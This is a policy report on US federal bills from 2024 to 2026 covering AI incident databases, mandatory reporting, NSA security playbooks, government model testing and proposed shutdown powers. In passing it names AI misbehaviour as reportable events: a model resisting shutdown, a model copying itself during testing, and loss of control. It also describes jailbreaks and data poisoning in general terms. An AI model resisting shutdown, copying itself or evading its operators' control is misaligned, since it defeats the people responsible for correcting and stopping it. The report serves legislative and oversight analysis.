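# US federal bills on AI security planning and incident response that stop short of shutdown powers, 2024–2026

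## What the bills do and what counts as a shutdown power

Since 2024, members of the US Congress have introduced several bills on the federal government's role in an AI emergency. Such emergencies include a foreign state stealing an advanced model, an attacker using one to break into a power grid, or a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' instructions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The bills mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Each bill defines these differently, by the computing power used in training or by what the model can do. The bills usually call for databases, mandatory reports, emergency plans and government testing. None of these measures is a shutdown power, but at least one bill, introduced in July 2026, would create one.

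In this report, a shutdown power is legal authority for an official to order a developer to stop, suspend, restrict or withdraw an AI model because it is dangerous. A fine for filing a safety report late is not a shutdown power, because the company's model keeps running. A court order to hand over records is not one either, because the court is enforcing a duty to produce records and has not judged the model.

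### From voluntary reports to halt orders

The lightest approach is voluntary reporting. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a program for collecting and tracking AI vulnerabilities and failures, which companies would not be required to report. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would run the program and keep a national database, in consultation with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

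The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would make incident reporting mandatory for developers whose models the Commerce Department has designated as risky. They would have to notify the department when an AI system has caused, suffered or revealed something dangerous. Examples include a model resisting shutdown or someone trying to steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it. Reports would be due within seven days after the developer knows, or reasonably believes, that a reportable event has happened. Failure to report could cost up to $2 million a day. No agency could use a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except over the reporting duty itself. Agencies could still act on the information to head off a risk to national security or public safety.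 The bill gives them no new power to stop a model, so they would need authority from another law to do that.

A third kind of provision requires government agencies to plan. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced as S. 2938, would have the Energy Department test advanced systems and then develop "recommended containment protocols, contingency planning, and mitigation strategies". Other bills use the word "playbook" for a written plan that sets out threats, protective measures and who does what in response. With a good playbook, officials know whom to call and what to ask for during an incident, but the company can still refuse.

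Other provisions give government evaluators access to models. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, S. 5061, would require providers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their frontier models at least 21 days before putting them on the market. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that the provider would not need approval to release a model or have to fix anything the testers found. The NSA would give the provider nonbinding guidance. Access is voluntary under the June 2026 executive order, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as stopping short of licensing.

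A release condition goes further. It requires a developer to do something before releasing a model and penalizes a breach, but no official judges the model's danger. The plainest example is in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which bars anyone from deploying an advanced system unless they take part in the Energy Department's testing program and supply the materials it requests, which may include code, training data and weights. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The two categories overlap, and what triggers the penalty matters more than the label. Warner's bill belongs partly here because a provider that released a model without giving the NSA access would face fines of at least $100,000 a day.

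The last measure is an order to halt an AI system, and only a bill that authorizes such an order grants a shutdown power. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July as H.R. 9917, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a system after determining that a serious incident had occurred.

### Why release conditions are the borderline case

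A release condition looks very much like a ban to a developer that has not cooperated. The company either withholds its product or pays at least $365 million a year to keep it on the market, and S. 2938 sets no upper limit on that amount.

Suppose the Energy Department's testers find that a model gives novices real help in making a biological weapon. If its developer has taken part in the program and handed over what the department asked for, nothing in the bill prevents the model's release. The developer gets a formal report on the risks and perhaps some recommended safeguards. Now suppose that the model is harmless but its developer refuses to share its training data. That model may not go on sale. Because the bill penalizes the refusal rather than the hazard, it stops short of a shutdown power.

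The bill still comes close to creating a shutdown power. It does not define "participate", it lets the department request whatever is necessary to run the program, and it does not say when testing must end. An Energy Secretary alarmed by a model could probably delay it for a while by making more requests. The text does not authorize such a delay, and a developer would presumably sue, but a few weeks can matter a good deal in an emergency.

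*Review* (2025), a post on the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News, took this worry further. It accepted that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight of developers, but argued that compulsory disclosure backed by a penalty amounts to "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into an active one. The description is fair, but the forecast is less convincing because Congress would have to act before the scheme could grow very far. Under S. 2938, the department can recommend a permanent system of oversight but cannot create one, and its program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

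The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from July, defines acceptable risk mitigation by weighing a frontier model's anticipated benefits against its level of catastrophic risk. This requires a judgment about danger, so whether the bill counts as granting a shutdown power depends on who makes that judgment and what order, if any, can follow from it.

### The agencies and their new names

Four parts of the government appear repeatedly in these bills. Before the bills, they could usually only make requests of AI developers.

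NIST is part of the Commerce Department. Its *Super intelligence* (2017) page describes its AI work as research, testing, guidelines and standards. Companies follow NIST standards because customers or insurers expect it or contracts call for it. The NIST office that tests frontier models was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has depended on developers agreeing to share their models.

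The center is also small and unsettled. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November, put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. One director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The center has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political pressure on the center's findings, while others think the arrangement could bring it influence and money. Several of the bills would give new work to the center or to NIST, its parent agency.

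The NSA collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its AI Security Center, now the Super Intelligence Security Center, works on protecting AI systems. The agency has classified knowledge of what foreign hackers are after that no civilian agency can match, but its role with companies is advisory. In October 2026 the NSA (2026) joined CAISSI, CISA and others in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intent. The agency is also reorganizing into five "mission centers", one of them for AI. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported in September that the future of some newer offices was unclear, including the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, under which the NSA's website lists the AI security office. An office named in a bill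 may therefore have moved by the time the bill becomes law.

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian federal networks and advises the companies that run critical infrastructure. It already has the closest thing to a halt order, because it can direct civilian federal agencies to disconnect a compromised product. It has no such authority over the company that sells the product to everyone else. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave CISA a part in setting up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, which is also voluntary.

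The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, which have supercomputers, secure buildings and staff with long experience of classified weapons work. These are useful for testing a model for dangerous knowledge, but the department has no general authority over the companies that build the models.

The new names come from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29. It directs executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the instruction covers correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, and that it uses the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law. An ordinary chatbot therefore counts as Super Intelligence.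 Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser also had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

Usage remains inconsistent. Giella found that half of the 12 science projects in one Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their descriptions, and Lieu has said that Congress will not adopt "Super Intelligence" as a term for AI in general. The bills use "artificial intelligence". S. 2938 also defines "artificial superintelligence", in the older sense of a system that could match or exceed people at most tasks and might escape their control.

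### How a bill advances, and why most do not

A member of the House or Senate sponsors a bill, and the chamber's leadership refers it to a committee. The committee may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to report it to the full chamber. Most bills never get that far. A reported bill must win a majority on the floor, pass the other chamber in identical words, and receive either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In the Senate, opponents can usually block a bill that has fewer than 60 votes out of 100.

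A bill must pass within one two-year Congress. Unfinished bills die when the term ends, and a sponsor who wants to try again must start over. Representative Deborah Ross introduced H.R. 9720, an early incident-reporting bill, on September 20, 2024, and the committee approved it by voice vote soon afterwards, according to LegiList's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) page. No further action was recorded before the 118th Congress ended. The 119th ends in early January 2027. Moran's reporting bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25, 2026, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) page, and King & Spalding thought in July that Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session closed.

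AI bills in general have fared no better. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, showed one enacted law as of August 3, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexually exploitative images published without consent. Nearly all the other bills were listed as "Introduced". However, a list of separate bills can miss provisions that become law, because Congress may enact text from a stalled bill as part of a larger one.

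The annual defense authorization act matters because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members who could not get floor time for a small AI bill try to attach it there. The intelligence authorization act, which often passes with it, is well suited to instructions for the NSA. Attempts to attach a measure can fail, as when some Republican legislators tried to add a moratorium on state AI regulation to must-pass legislation (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). Text can also move into a broader policy bill. One from Senator Marsha Blackburn has a title whose headings match the operative sections of S. 2938, which cover the obligation to participate, the penalties and the evaluation program.

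Congress normally creates a program in one act and funds it in a separate appropriation, which may never come. S. 2938 would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a classified testing program but, as Chemical Facility Security News noted, provides no new funding. An agency in that position can take staff off other work, miss the deadline, or set up a minimal program that technically complies.

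### Preparation or substitute

If an AI emergency came before Congress had acted, a president would probably turn to older, more general powers. The Defense Production Act has let presidents direct industrial production and demand information from companies. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets them block transactions linked to a foreign threat, and the Communications Act lets them close communications facilities in wartime. Congress wrote none of these laws for AI emergencies, and a developer could challenge their use in court. Still, the Commerce Department applied export controls to one company's models in June 2026.

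It is hard to say whether the newer bills would improve that position. An official who can order a shutdown needs to know which models exist, what has gone wrong, and how to isolate a system without also disabling a hospital. Reports, tests and plans could supply that knowledge. Moran's bill would allow agencies to use a report to counter a threat to public safety, so an official who later gained a shutdown power could act on what the reports contained. S. 2938 would require the Energy Department to give Congress proposals for licensing, and options for managing superintelligence up to and including nationalization.

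It is unclear whether laws that create a database and a testing program will lead to emergency shutdown powers or take their place. Once Congress has passed them, it can tell voters that it has dealt with the problem. Agencies may spend years and scarce money learning to monitor systems they have no authority to stop, and companies that have accepted the paperwork will have a new argument against stronger rules.

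## Voluntary databases of AI incidents and flaws

Since 2024, four bills have proposed that the federal government collect voluntary reports of AI failures, or at least study how to do so. Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the first, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 4230), in May 2024. Representative Deborah Ross followed with H.R. 9720 that September and H.R. 9333 in June 2026. Warner proposed the idea again in July 2026, in sections 4 and 5 of the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), which would also give the NSA access to frontier models before release. All four bills build on the government's existing systems for tracking flaws in ordinary software.

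### How the government catalogs software flaws

CISA sponsors the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which gives each publicly known flaw its own number so that a vendor, a researcher and a hospital's IT department can be sure they are talking about the same flaw. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes in the numbered entries. NIST analysts then enrich them by adding a description, a severity score and a list of the affected software. The hospital can compare that list with what it has installed and decide what to fix first.

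Some flaws in AI software fit this system well. In April 2025 CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors deal with flaws, listed several in PyTorch Lightning, a toolkit for training AI models. The listing covers version 2.4.0 and earlier, so users can check their version number to see whether the flaws affect them.

The system is overloaded, though. CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026). NIST enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. The Record (2026) reported that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than in the same period of 2025. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference in April, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's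 *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

NIST still lists every entry in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), but it now adds information only to those that meet its priority criteria, such as those in a federal catalog of flaws that attackers have already exploited. It also gave up on clearing a backlog that had been growing since early 2024, and moved the unprocessed entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled" (NIST, 2026). If a bill sends AI flaws to the NVD, NIST will therefore list them but may not add information to them.

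### Why AI flaws fit badly

Three weeks after the PyTorch Lightning entry, CERT/CC listed two "systemic jailbreaks" that worked on multiple companies' AI services. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets around its safeguards, for example by presenting a forbidden request as fiction.

It is hard to write a useful NVD entry for a jailbreak. The entry should name the affected product and version, but a jailbreak may work on several companies' models at once, and a company can change the model behind a chatbot without telling users. The entry also needs a severity score, which is usually based on how far an attacker could read data, alter it or knock a system offline. A jailbreak may allow none of these, and its danger depends on what someone asks the chatbot.

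A programmer can usually repair ordinary software by changing the faulty code. An AI model's vulnerability to manipulative prompts is harder to fix because it comes from training and there is no single line of code to patch. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but a reworded version of the same prompt may still work. This also complicates the usual disclosure process, in which a researcher tells the vendor privately, waits for a patch and then publishes. Without a definite patch, it is unclear how long the researcher should wait.

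In the press release *Warner, Tillis Introduce Legislation to Advance Security of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (2024), Warner's office argued that attacks on AI often look nothing like conventional exploits. To address this, S. 4230 would have NIST fit AI vulnerabilities into the NVD "to the greatest extent practicable" and develop separate procedures for those that did not fit. CISA would do the same for the CVE program. Both agencies would have 180 days, but in that time they would only have to "initiate a process" for updating the NVD and the CVE program.

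H.R. 9720 and S. 5061 repeat the instruction to NIST almost word for word, though H.R. 9720 sets no deadline. S. 4230 was vague about whether jailbreaks count as AI security vulnerabilities. The definition in S. 5061 expressly covers weaknesses open to attacks that get around a model's "safety, alignment, or access control mechanisms", which fairly describes a jailbreak.

Section 5 of S. 5061 also addresses the backlog. NIST would have 180 days to produce a plan for reforming the NVD, given how many software flaws AI systems are now finding, and to start using advanced AI to describe those flaws. That seems sensible, since human analysts already can't keep up, but the section provides no money for it.

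### Four versions of one idea

S. 4230, the most direct of the early proposals, would have had NIST set up a public database of AI incidents within a year, drawing on voluntary submissions and public reports. NIST could have entered an accident described in a newspaper even if the company involved had not reported it. It would have given priority to incidents that occurred in critical infrastructure, had severe effects or involved widely used systems.

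IBM, the Information Technology Industry Council (a trade association), and the Center for AI Policy (an advocacy group) endorsed S. 4230. IBM also asked Congress to fund the work adequately. But the bill never got past its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 1, 2024, according to BillTrack50 (2024), and it expired when that Congress ended. The bill also called for an AI Security Center at the NSA. Congress included such a center, but not the database, in the intelligence authorization act for 2025, which passed as part of that year's defense act.

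Ross's more cautious H.R. 9720 would have had NIST bring together companies, academics, civil society groups and agencies "to consider the development of a process" for voluntary tracking of substantial incidents, and report to Congress within three years. The group would also have judged whether such tracking was useful and worth its cost. The work depended on congressional funding, and the bill gave NIST no new enforcement authority.

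The bill "sailed through" the House Science Committee five days after its introduction, according to CyberScoop's *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024). In *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that NIST would need three more employees, at about $250,000 each per year, and that the bill would cost $3 million over 2025–2029. It found no mandate on the private sector. That budget is very small by federal standards and fits a study much better than a working national database. The full House never voted on the bill.

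Ross tried again with H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), this time with the Republican Jeff Hurd and the Democrat Don Beyer. Ross's office described it as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models, through processes similar to the NVD's. The version the committee adopted, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), would provide a new or adapted national database for flaws, but another study for incidents, in much the same words as in 2024.

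This bill defines a "flaw" as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone or something to violate "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not involve malice or harm. A jailbreak clearly qualifies, and so does a model that gives dangerous medical advice without any prompting trick. Almost any unwanted answer might qualify too, because the text does not specify whose policy counts or how to identify an implicit one. NIST would have to work out criteria for inclusion with outside groups and consider definitions for nine overlapping terms, including "accidents", "failures", "hazards" and "adverse events".

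The House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9333 on June 25, 2026, in a session on a batch of AI and data center bills that *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) described as bipartisan. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of these bills had reached the House floor.

S. 5061 returns to S. 4230's plan for a public incident database within a year and adds stronger protection for those who report. It has less political backing than its predecessor. Tillis, a Republican, co-sponsored the 2024 bill, but the new one had no cosponsors when AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) page recorded its introduction. PolicySoup's *S. 5061* (2026) page showed a referral to the Senate Commerce Committee and no later activity.

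| Bill | Who may report | Who receives reports | What becomes public | What stays confidential | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4230 (2024) | Companies, public bodies, civil society groups, academic researchers | NIST, with CISA | A database of incidents | Identities of those affected, unless they consent | 1 year |
| H.R. 9720 (2024) | Left to the study | Nobody yet; NIST runs the study | No database; a report goes to Congress | No rule | 3 years for the report |
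| H.R. 9333 (2026) | Not specified | NIST, or a university or research institution it chooses | A national database of flaws; how much of it is public is left open | No rule; NIST helps develop disclosure norms | None for the database; 3 years for a report |
| S. 5061 (2026) | Same groups as S. 4230 | NIST, with CISA | A database of incidents | The submissions themselves, and identities of those affected unless they consent | 1 year |

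### Safety incidents and security incidents

S. 5061 sorts incidents into two kinds. A *safety incident* is an event that materially increases the risk that operating an AI system leads to a state in which "human life, health, property, or the environment ...". A *security incident* is an event that materially increases either the risk that an unauthorized party can extract information about the system's behavior or characteristics, or the ability to manipulate the system to subvert the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of that system or a neighboring one.

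The safety definition covers events that could harm people or their surroundings, whatever the cause. If a hospital's scheduling model began pushing urgent patients down the list after a routine update, that would be a safety incident even though no attacker was involved. The security definition covers what someone could do to the system, whether or not anyone is in danger, so the theft of a model's weights would count even if the thief never ran them. An attacker who took over an AI system controlling a water plant would cause both kinds of incident.

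Neither definition requires actual harm, so a near-miss can count as an incident under the bill if it "materially" increased the risk. S. 4230 lacked that qualifier and covered any event that increased the risk, which on a literal reading might include almost every software update. S. 5061 would give NIST 180 days to publish nonbinding examples of what counts as a material increase.

Warner made two other changes to the definitions. The 2024 text included "physical or psychological harm", while the new one lists only danger to life, health, property or the environment. A chatbot that deepens a user's mental crisis probably still qualifies under "health", but a developer could dispute that more easily. The 2024 text also referred to manipulation by a "third party". S. 5061 drops that phrase from the part on manipulation, so it more easily covers sabotage by a company's own employee.

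### A jailbreak under S. 5061

Suppose a university researcher finds a prompt, already circulating online, that makes three companies' chatbots explain how to disable safety equipment in a chemical plant. Academic researchers are among the groups that may report, so the researcher sends the details to NIST. Other people may well have noticed the same problem, and NIST would link their reports under one incident identifier, much as the CVE program gives each flaw one number.

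NIST would then decide whether the event belongs in the database. The spread of the method plausibly raises the risk to life and property, which would make the event a safety incident. It may also be a security incident if "integrity" covers a model's obedience to its developer's rules. NIST would identify causal factors in the system, in how the companies deployed it and in how people used or misused it. The case should get priority because millions of people use the chatbots.

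NIST must consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident. The developer cannot veto publication, but the bill sets no time limit for the consultation. The bill does not require consultation for incidents that concern only security, even though publishing a security problem too early can give attackers a working method.

The published entry must anonymize "those affected". The bill does not define the phrase, so it is unclear whether it covers the three companies or only people in danger. Even if it covers the companies, anonymizing the entry would do little to hide them, because few companies make frontier models and an explanation of how the system contributed to an incident may well reveal which system it was.

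The flaw behind the incident would go to the CVE program and the NVD, if CISA and NIST had by then found a way to record it. The companies would presumably try to block the method, but sections 4 and 5 neither require them to nor let NIST restrict the chatbots in the meantime.

### Whether companies would report

An obvious objection to voluntary reporting is that companies will not disclose facts that damage them. A developer that reports a dangerous failure risks bad press, lawsuits and awkward questions from customers, and the public database might make it look more dangerous than rivals that say nothing.

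Supporters reply that confidential reporting has worked elsewhere. Warner and Tillis (2024), in *The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, argued that records of incidents and near-misses let organizations spot trends, and that reporting had strengthened aviation's safety culture. Warner's office, in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), described the reporting system in S. 5061 as "modeled after the aviation industry's safety reporting framework".

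In cybersecurity, a largely voluntary disclosure system produces the tens of thousands of entries that NIST enriches each year, and its problem is too many reports. But a software vendor is often not the only one who knows about a flaw in its program. An independent researcher who has found the flaw can publish it if the vendor stays silent, so the vendor does better to cooperate and announce a patch. The same pressure would work for jailbreaks, because anyone with a chatbot account can look for them.

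A voluntary database would work much less well for events inside a laboratory. If a model under test tries to copy itself to another machine, or an employee steals part of its weights, perhaps a few dozen people know, all of them employed by the developer. We can infer little from the CVE figures about whether companies would report such events.

Aviation is closer to this problem, because a pilot is often the only witness to a mistake in the cockpit. The main US system for confidential aviation reports encourages pilots to come forward in two ways. NASA, which is not the aviation regulator, receives the reports and removes the names. The regulator generally does not use the reports to punish people, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person involved reported them promptly. Aviation also requires accidents to be reported, so the voluntary system does not have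 to cover the worst events.

S. 5061 copies only some of this. Submissions would be exempt from federal, state, local and tribal public-records laws, and a company would not lose trade-secret protection or legal privilege by sending one. This is a considerable improvement on S. 4230, which provided for confidentiality without such an exemption, and H.R. 9333, which has no confidentiality clause. Like NASA, NIST has no general power to regulate the companies that would report to it, but another section of the bill would have NIST notify the Attorney General when a company releases a frontier model without giving the NSA access.

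The larger gap is that section 4 does not stop other agencies from acting on a report or keep reports out of lawsuits. Immunity from federal fines might not help developers much, because there are currently few federal AI penalties to waive. Protection from private lawsuits and state regulators, which the bill does not offer, would help them more, but it could also leave injured people without compensation.

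S. 5061 also lacks what may be the most useful part of the aviation model, reporting by individuals. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can submit reports even if their employers object. The bill lists private sector entities, public sector organizations, civil society groups and academic researchers. That list does not clearly include an engineer at an AI company who has seen something alarming that managers want kept quiet. Adding "individuals" would probably bring in more inside information than any promise of confidentiality to companies, though the engineer would still need protection from being fired.

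As drafted, the database would probably contain mostly jailbreaks, public accidents and flaws that outsiders can find. These reports would still help customers and researchers, and could help NIST notice weaknesses shared by several companies' products. The database would be least reliable for attempted thefts of model weights and signs of loss of control during testing, which officials would most want to know about early in an emergency. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would instead make reporting such events compulsory.

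## Agency playbooks and threat assessments

Some of the bills direct a federal agency to write a plan or study a threat, and usually to report to Congress, but impose no duties on AI companies. The main example is the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which would have the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" for protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign governments and other well-funded groups. Congress enacted a much shorter version in December 2025. Other bills deal with terrorists' use of AI and with AI that could help someone make a biological weapon.

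### What the playbook would contain

Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the House bill, H.R. 3919, on June 11, 2025, with another Republican and two Democrats. According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, LaHood argued that the Chinese Communist Party was "aggressively targeting" American AI.

The bill covers advanced AI with capabilities that, in the NSA director's judgment, would pose a grave threat to national security if the AI were stolen. Its examples are systems that match or exceed human experts in areas such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomous action and self-improvement. The bill sets no threshold for computing power, so the director could include a small model and exclude a larger one, depending on how dangerous each is. The bill covers both government and private models.

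The definition of theft is also broad, covering unauthorized copying of a model's weights, its design, or the "core algorithmic insights" behind it. The thief might be a hacker, a bribed employee, or a spy using a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from clues such as a chip's power use. The definition also includes "exploitation of public interfaces". That seems to cover distillation, in which a rival sends a chatbot huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

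The NSA would have to look for weaknesses at AI developers and their data centers, focusing on those that ordinary computer systems do not have. It would identify the components and know-how that would help a thief most, and set out ways to detect, prevent and respond to cyberattacks. The know-how may be hardest to protect, because an engineer who leaves for a foreign competitor can remember how a model was trained without taking any files.

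The last two parts of the playbook are more ambitious. The NSA would have to identify the levels of security, "if any", that would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI. It would then analyze how the government would be involved and describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government setting. The analysis would have to consider security clearances, protection of weights, counterintelligence, and "contingency and emergency response plans", which is the bill's only mention of emergency plans.

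Under a separate clause, the passage on levels of security does not authorize or require "any regulatory or enforcement action". The rest of the bill also gives the NSA nothing to enforce. If the agency concluded that only a government facility could protect a certain model, it could tell Congress, but the company could still keep the model in its own data center.

### How the NSA would consult developers

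The NSA would have to talk to prominent developers and researchers before finishing the playbook. It would review companies' documents on security and risk, including their scaling policies, which describe how a company will tighten its safeguards as its models become more capable. It would also interview experts, hold roundtables and visit the facilities where companies develop AI. The bill gives the agency no right of entry, so a company could refuse a visit.

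The NSA would have to work with a federally funded research center that has studied how to protect AI models from nation-states. This description fits RAND, which published a long study of the subject in 2024.

H.R. 3919 exempts all these discussions from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires outside groups that advise the government to hold open meetings and have a balanced membership. The exemption makes sense, since developers would not describe their weaknesses at a public meeting. But it would also let the NSA hear mostly from the largest companies, and outsiders would have no easy way to find out what those companies had asked for.

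The NSA would send the congressional intelligence committees a progress report within 90 days of enactment and a report on the playbook within 270 days. The second report would need a version for companies and a version for the public, and could have a classified annex. The playbook would have an unclassified part with general guidelines, but its detailed methods and intelligence assessments could stay classified. A company's security staff might therefore learn what to do without learning which attacks prompted the advice.

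The bill authorizes no new money. In a September 2025 review, Chemical Facility Security News suggested that leaving out spending and regulatory authority would remove many of the concerns Republicans might have. It also called the playbook a good starting point for cybersecurity requirements in a future Congress more open to regulation.

### The Senate version

Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced the companion bill, S. 3202, in November 2025. FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* described what the bill would produce as a playbook, but the bill's own term is "guidance". AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025).

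S. 3202 covers the same AI systems as the House bill but a wider range of attacks. It adds sabotage, such as corrupting training data so that the finished model has a hidden fault, and also covers the AI supply chain, meaning the data, software and computers that developers use to build and run models. The NSA would have to write about specific protections, including procedures for guarding weights, vetting employees and controlling access to networks. It would also have to prepare classified briefings for service providers and consult other agencies as appropriate, among them CAISI and the Commerce Department's export control bureau.

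The Senate bill is more practical than the House bill but omits the study of government involvement and the disclaimer. Because the disclaimer applied only to that study, omitting it gives the NSA no extra power. The reports would be due after 180 and 365 days.

### What Congress enacted

Congress eventually amended section 6504 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, which had given the AI Security Center a statutory basis. The NSA had already set up the center in 2023. According to Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions* (2024), officials wanted to build relationships with leading AI companies to keep foreign nations from tampering with the companies' models or stealing their advances.

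AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")* gives the center two functions. The center must develop guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence", meaning techniques for extracting information about an AI system or learning how to manipulate it, in order to undermine that system or a neighboring one. It must also promote the secure use of AI among defense contractors and the managers of national security systems. The NSA director can add other functions. The director cannot close the center until at least three years after enactment, and must give Congress the reasons six months before closing it.

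The House Intelligence Committee put most of H.R. 3919 into section 411 of its intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2026. The committee kept the title "AI Security Playbook", the study of government involvement and the disclaimer. It gave the NSA more time and added other agencies to the consultation, but removed the words "contingency and emergency response plans".

The final law cut much more. Congress passed the intelligence act as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on December 18, 2025. Section 6601 gives the AI Security Center the added job of writing guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile foreign governments.

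*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (AGORA, 2025) requires the NSA to identify vulnerabilities, the parts of the supply chain that would most help an adversary, and strategies for handling cyber threats. The agency must publish the guidance but may do so at a classified level. It may work with companies "on a voluntary basis" and provide computing resources, but it does not have to consult anyone.

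| | H.R. 3919 | House intelligence bill, section 411 | S. 3202 | Section 6601 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Theft by nation-states and other well-resourced actors | Same as H.R. 3919 | Theft or sabotage by well-resourced foreign actors | Theft or sabotage by nation-states |
| Study of government involvement | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Emergency plans | Part of that study | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
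| Consultation with developers | Required | Required | Required | Optional |
| Reports to Congress | 90 and 270 days | 180 days and 1 year | 180 and 365 days | None |
| Public version | Required | Required | Required | Not required |
| Disclaimer of regulatory action | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The Senate and House intelligence committees did not explain why they cut down the playbook. Their *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* comments on several other AI provisions but not on section 6601.

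The statement shows the risk of relying on orders to agencies. The previous year's act had required officials to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine, but the committees complained that it still did not exist and that the intelligence agencies had been unresponsive to repeated inquiries. The committees gave the officials 30 days to create it. Section 6601 has no deadline or reporting requirement, so Congress might not learn that the NSA's guidance was late or thin unless someone asked.

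The defense act's other AI planning provisions mostly concern the Pentagon's own systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a department-wide AI security policy that must address jailbreaks, data poisoning and unauthorized access. The act also creates a steering committee on advanced AI and a team to write a framework for assessing AI models. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, noted that senior officials will use the committee to set policy on the risks of artificial general intelligence.

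Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to develop physical security and cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys. Developers can ignore NSA guidance, but those that want defense contracts may have to meet these requirements, at least for the systems they sell to the military.

### The fiscal 2027 bills

Section 701 of the Senate's next intelligence bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, would start a three-year pilot program in which the AI Security Center shares intelligence with AI companies about foreign attempts to steal, sabotage or misuse their systems. Company employees with security clearances could see classified material, and the NSA could prepare less sensitive versions for others. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) reported in a press release that it had approved the bill 14–3 in May 2026.

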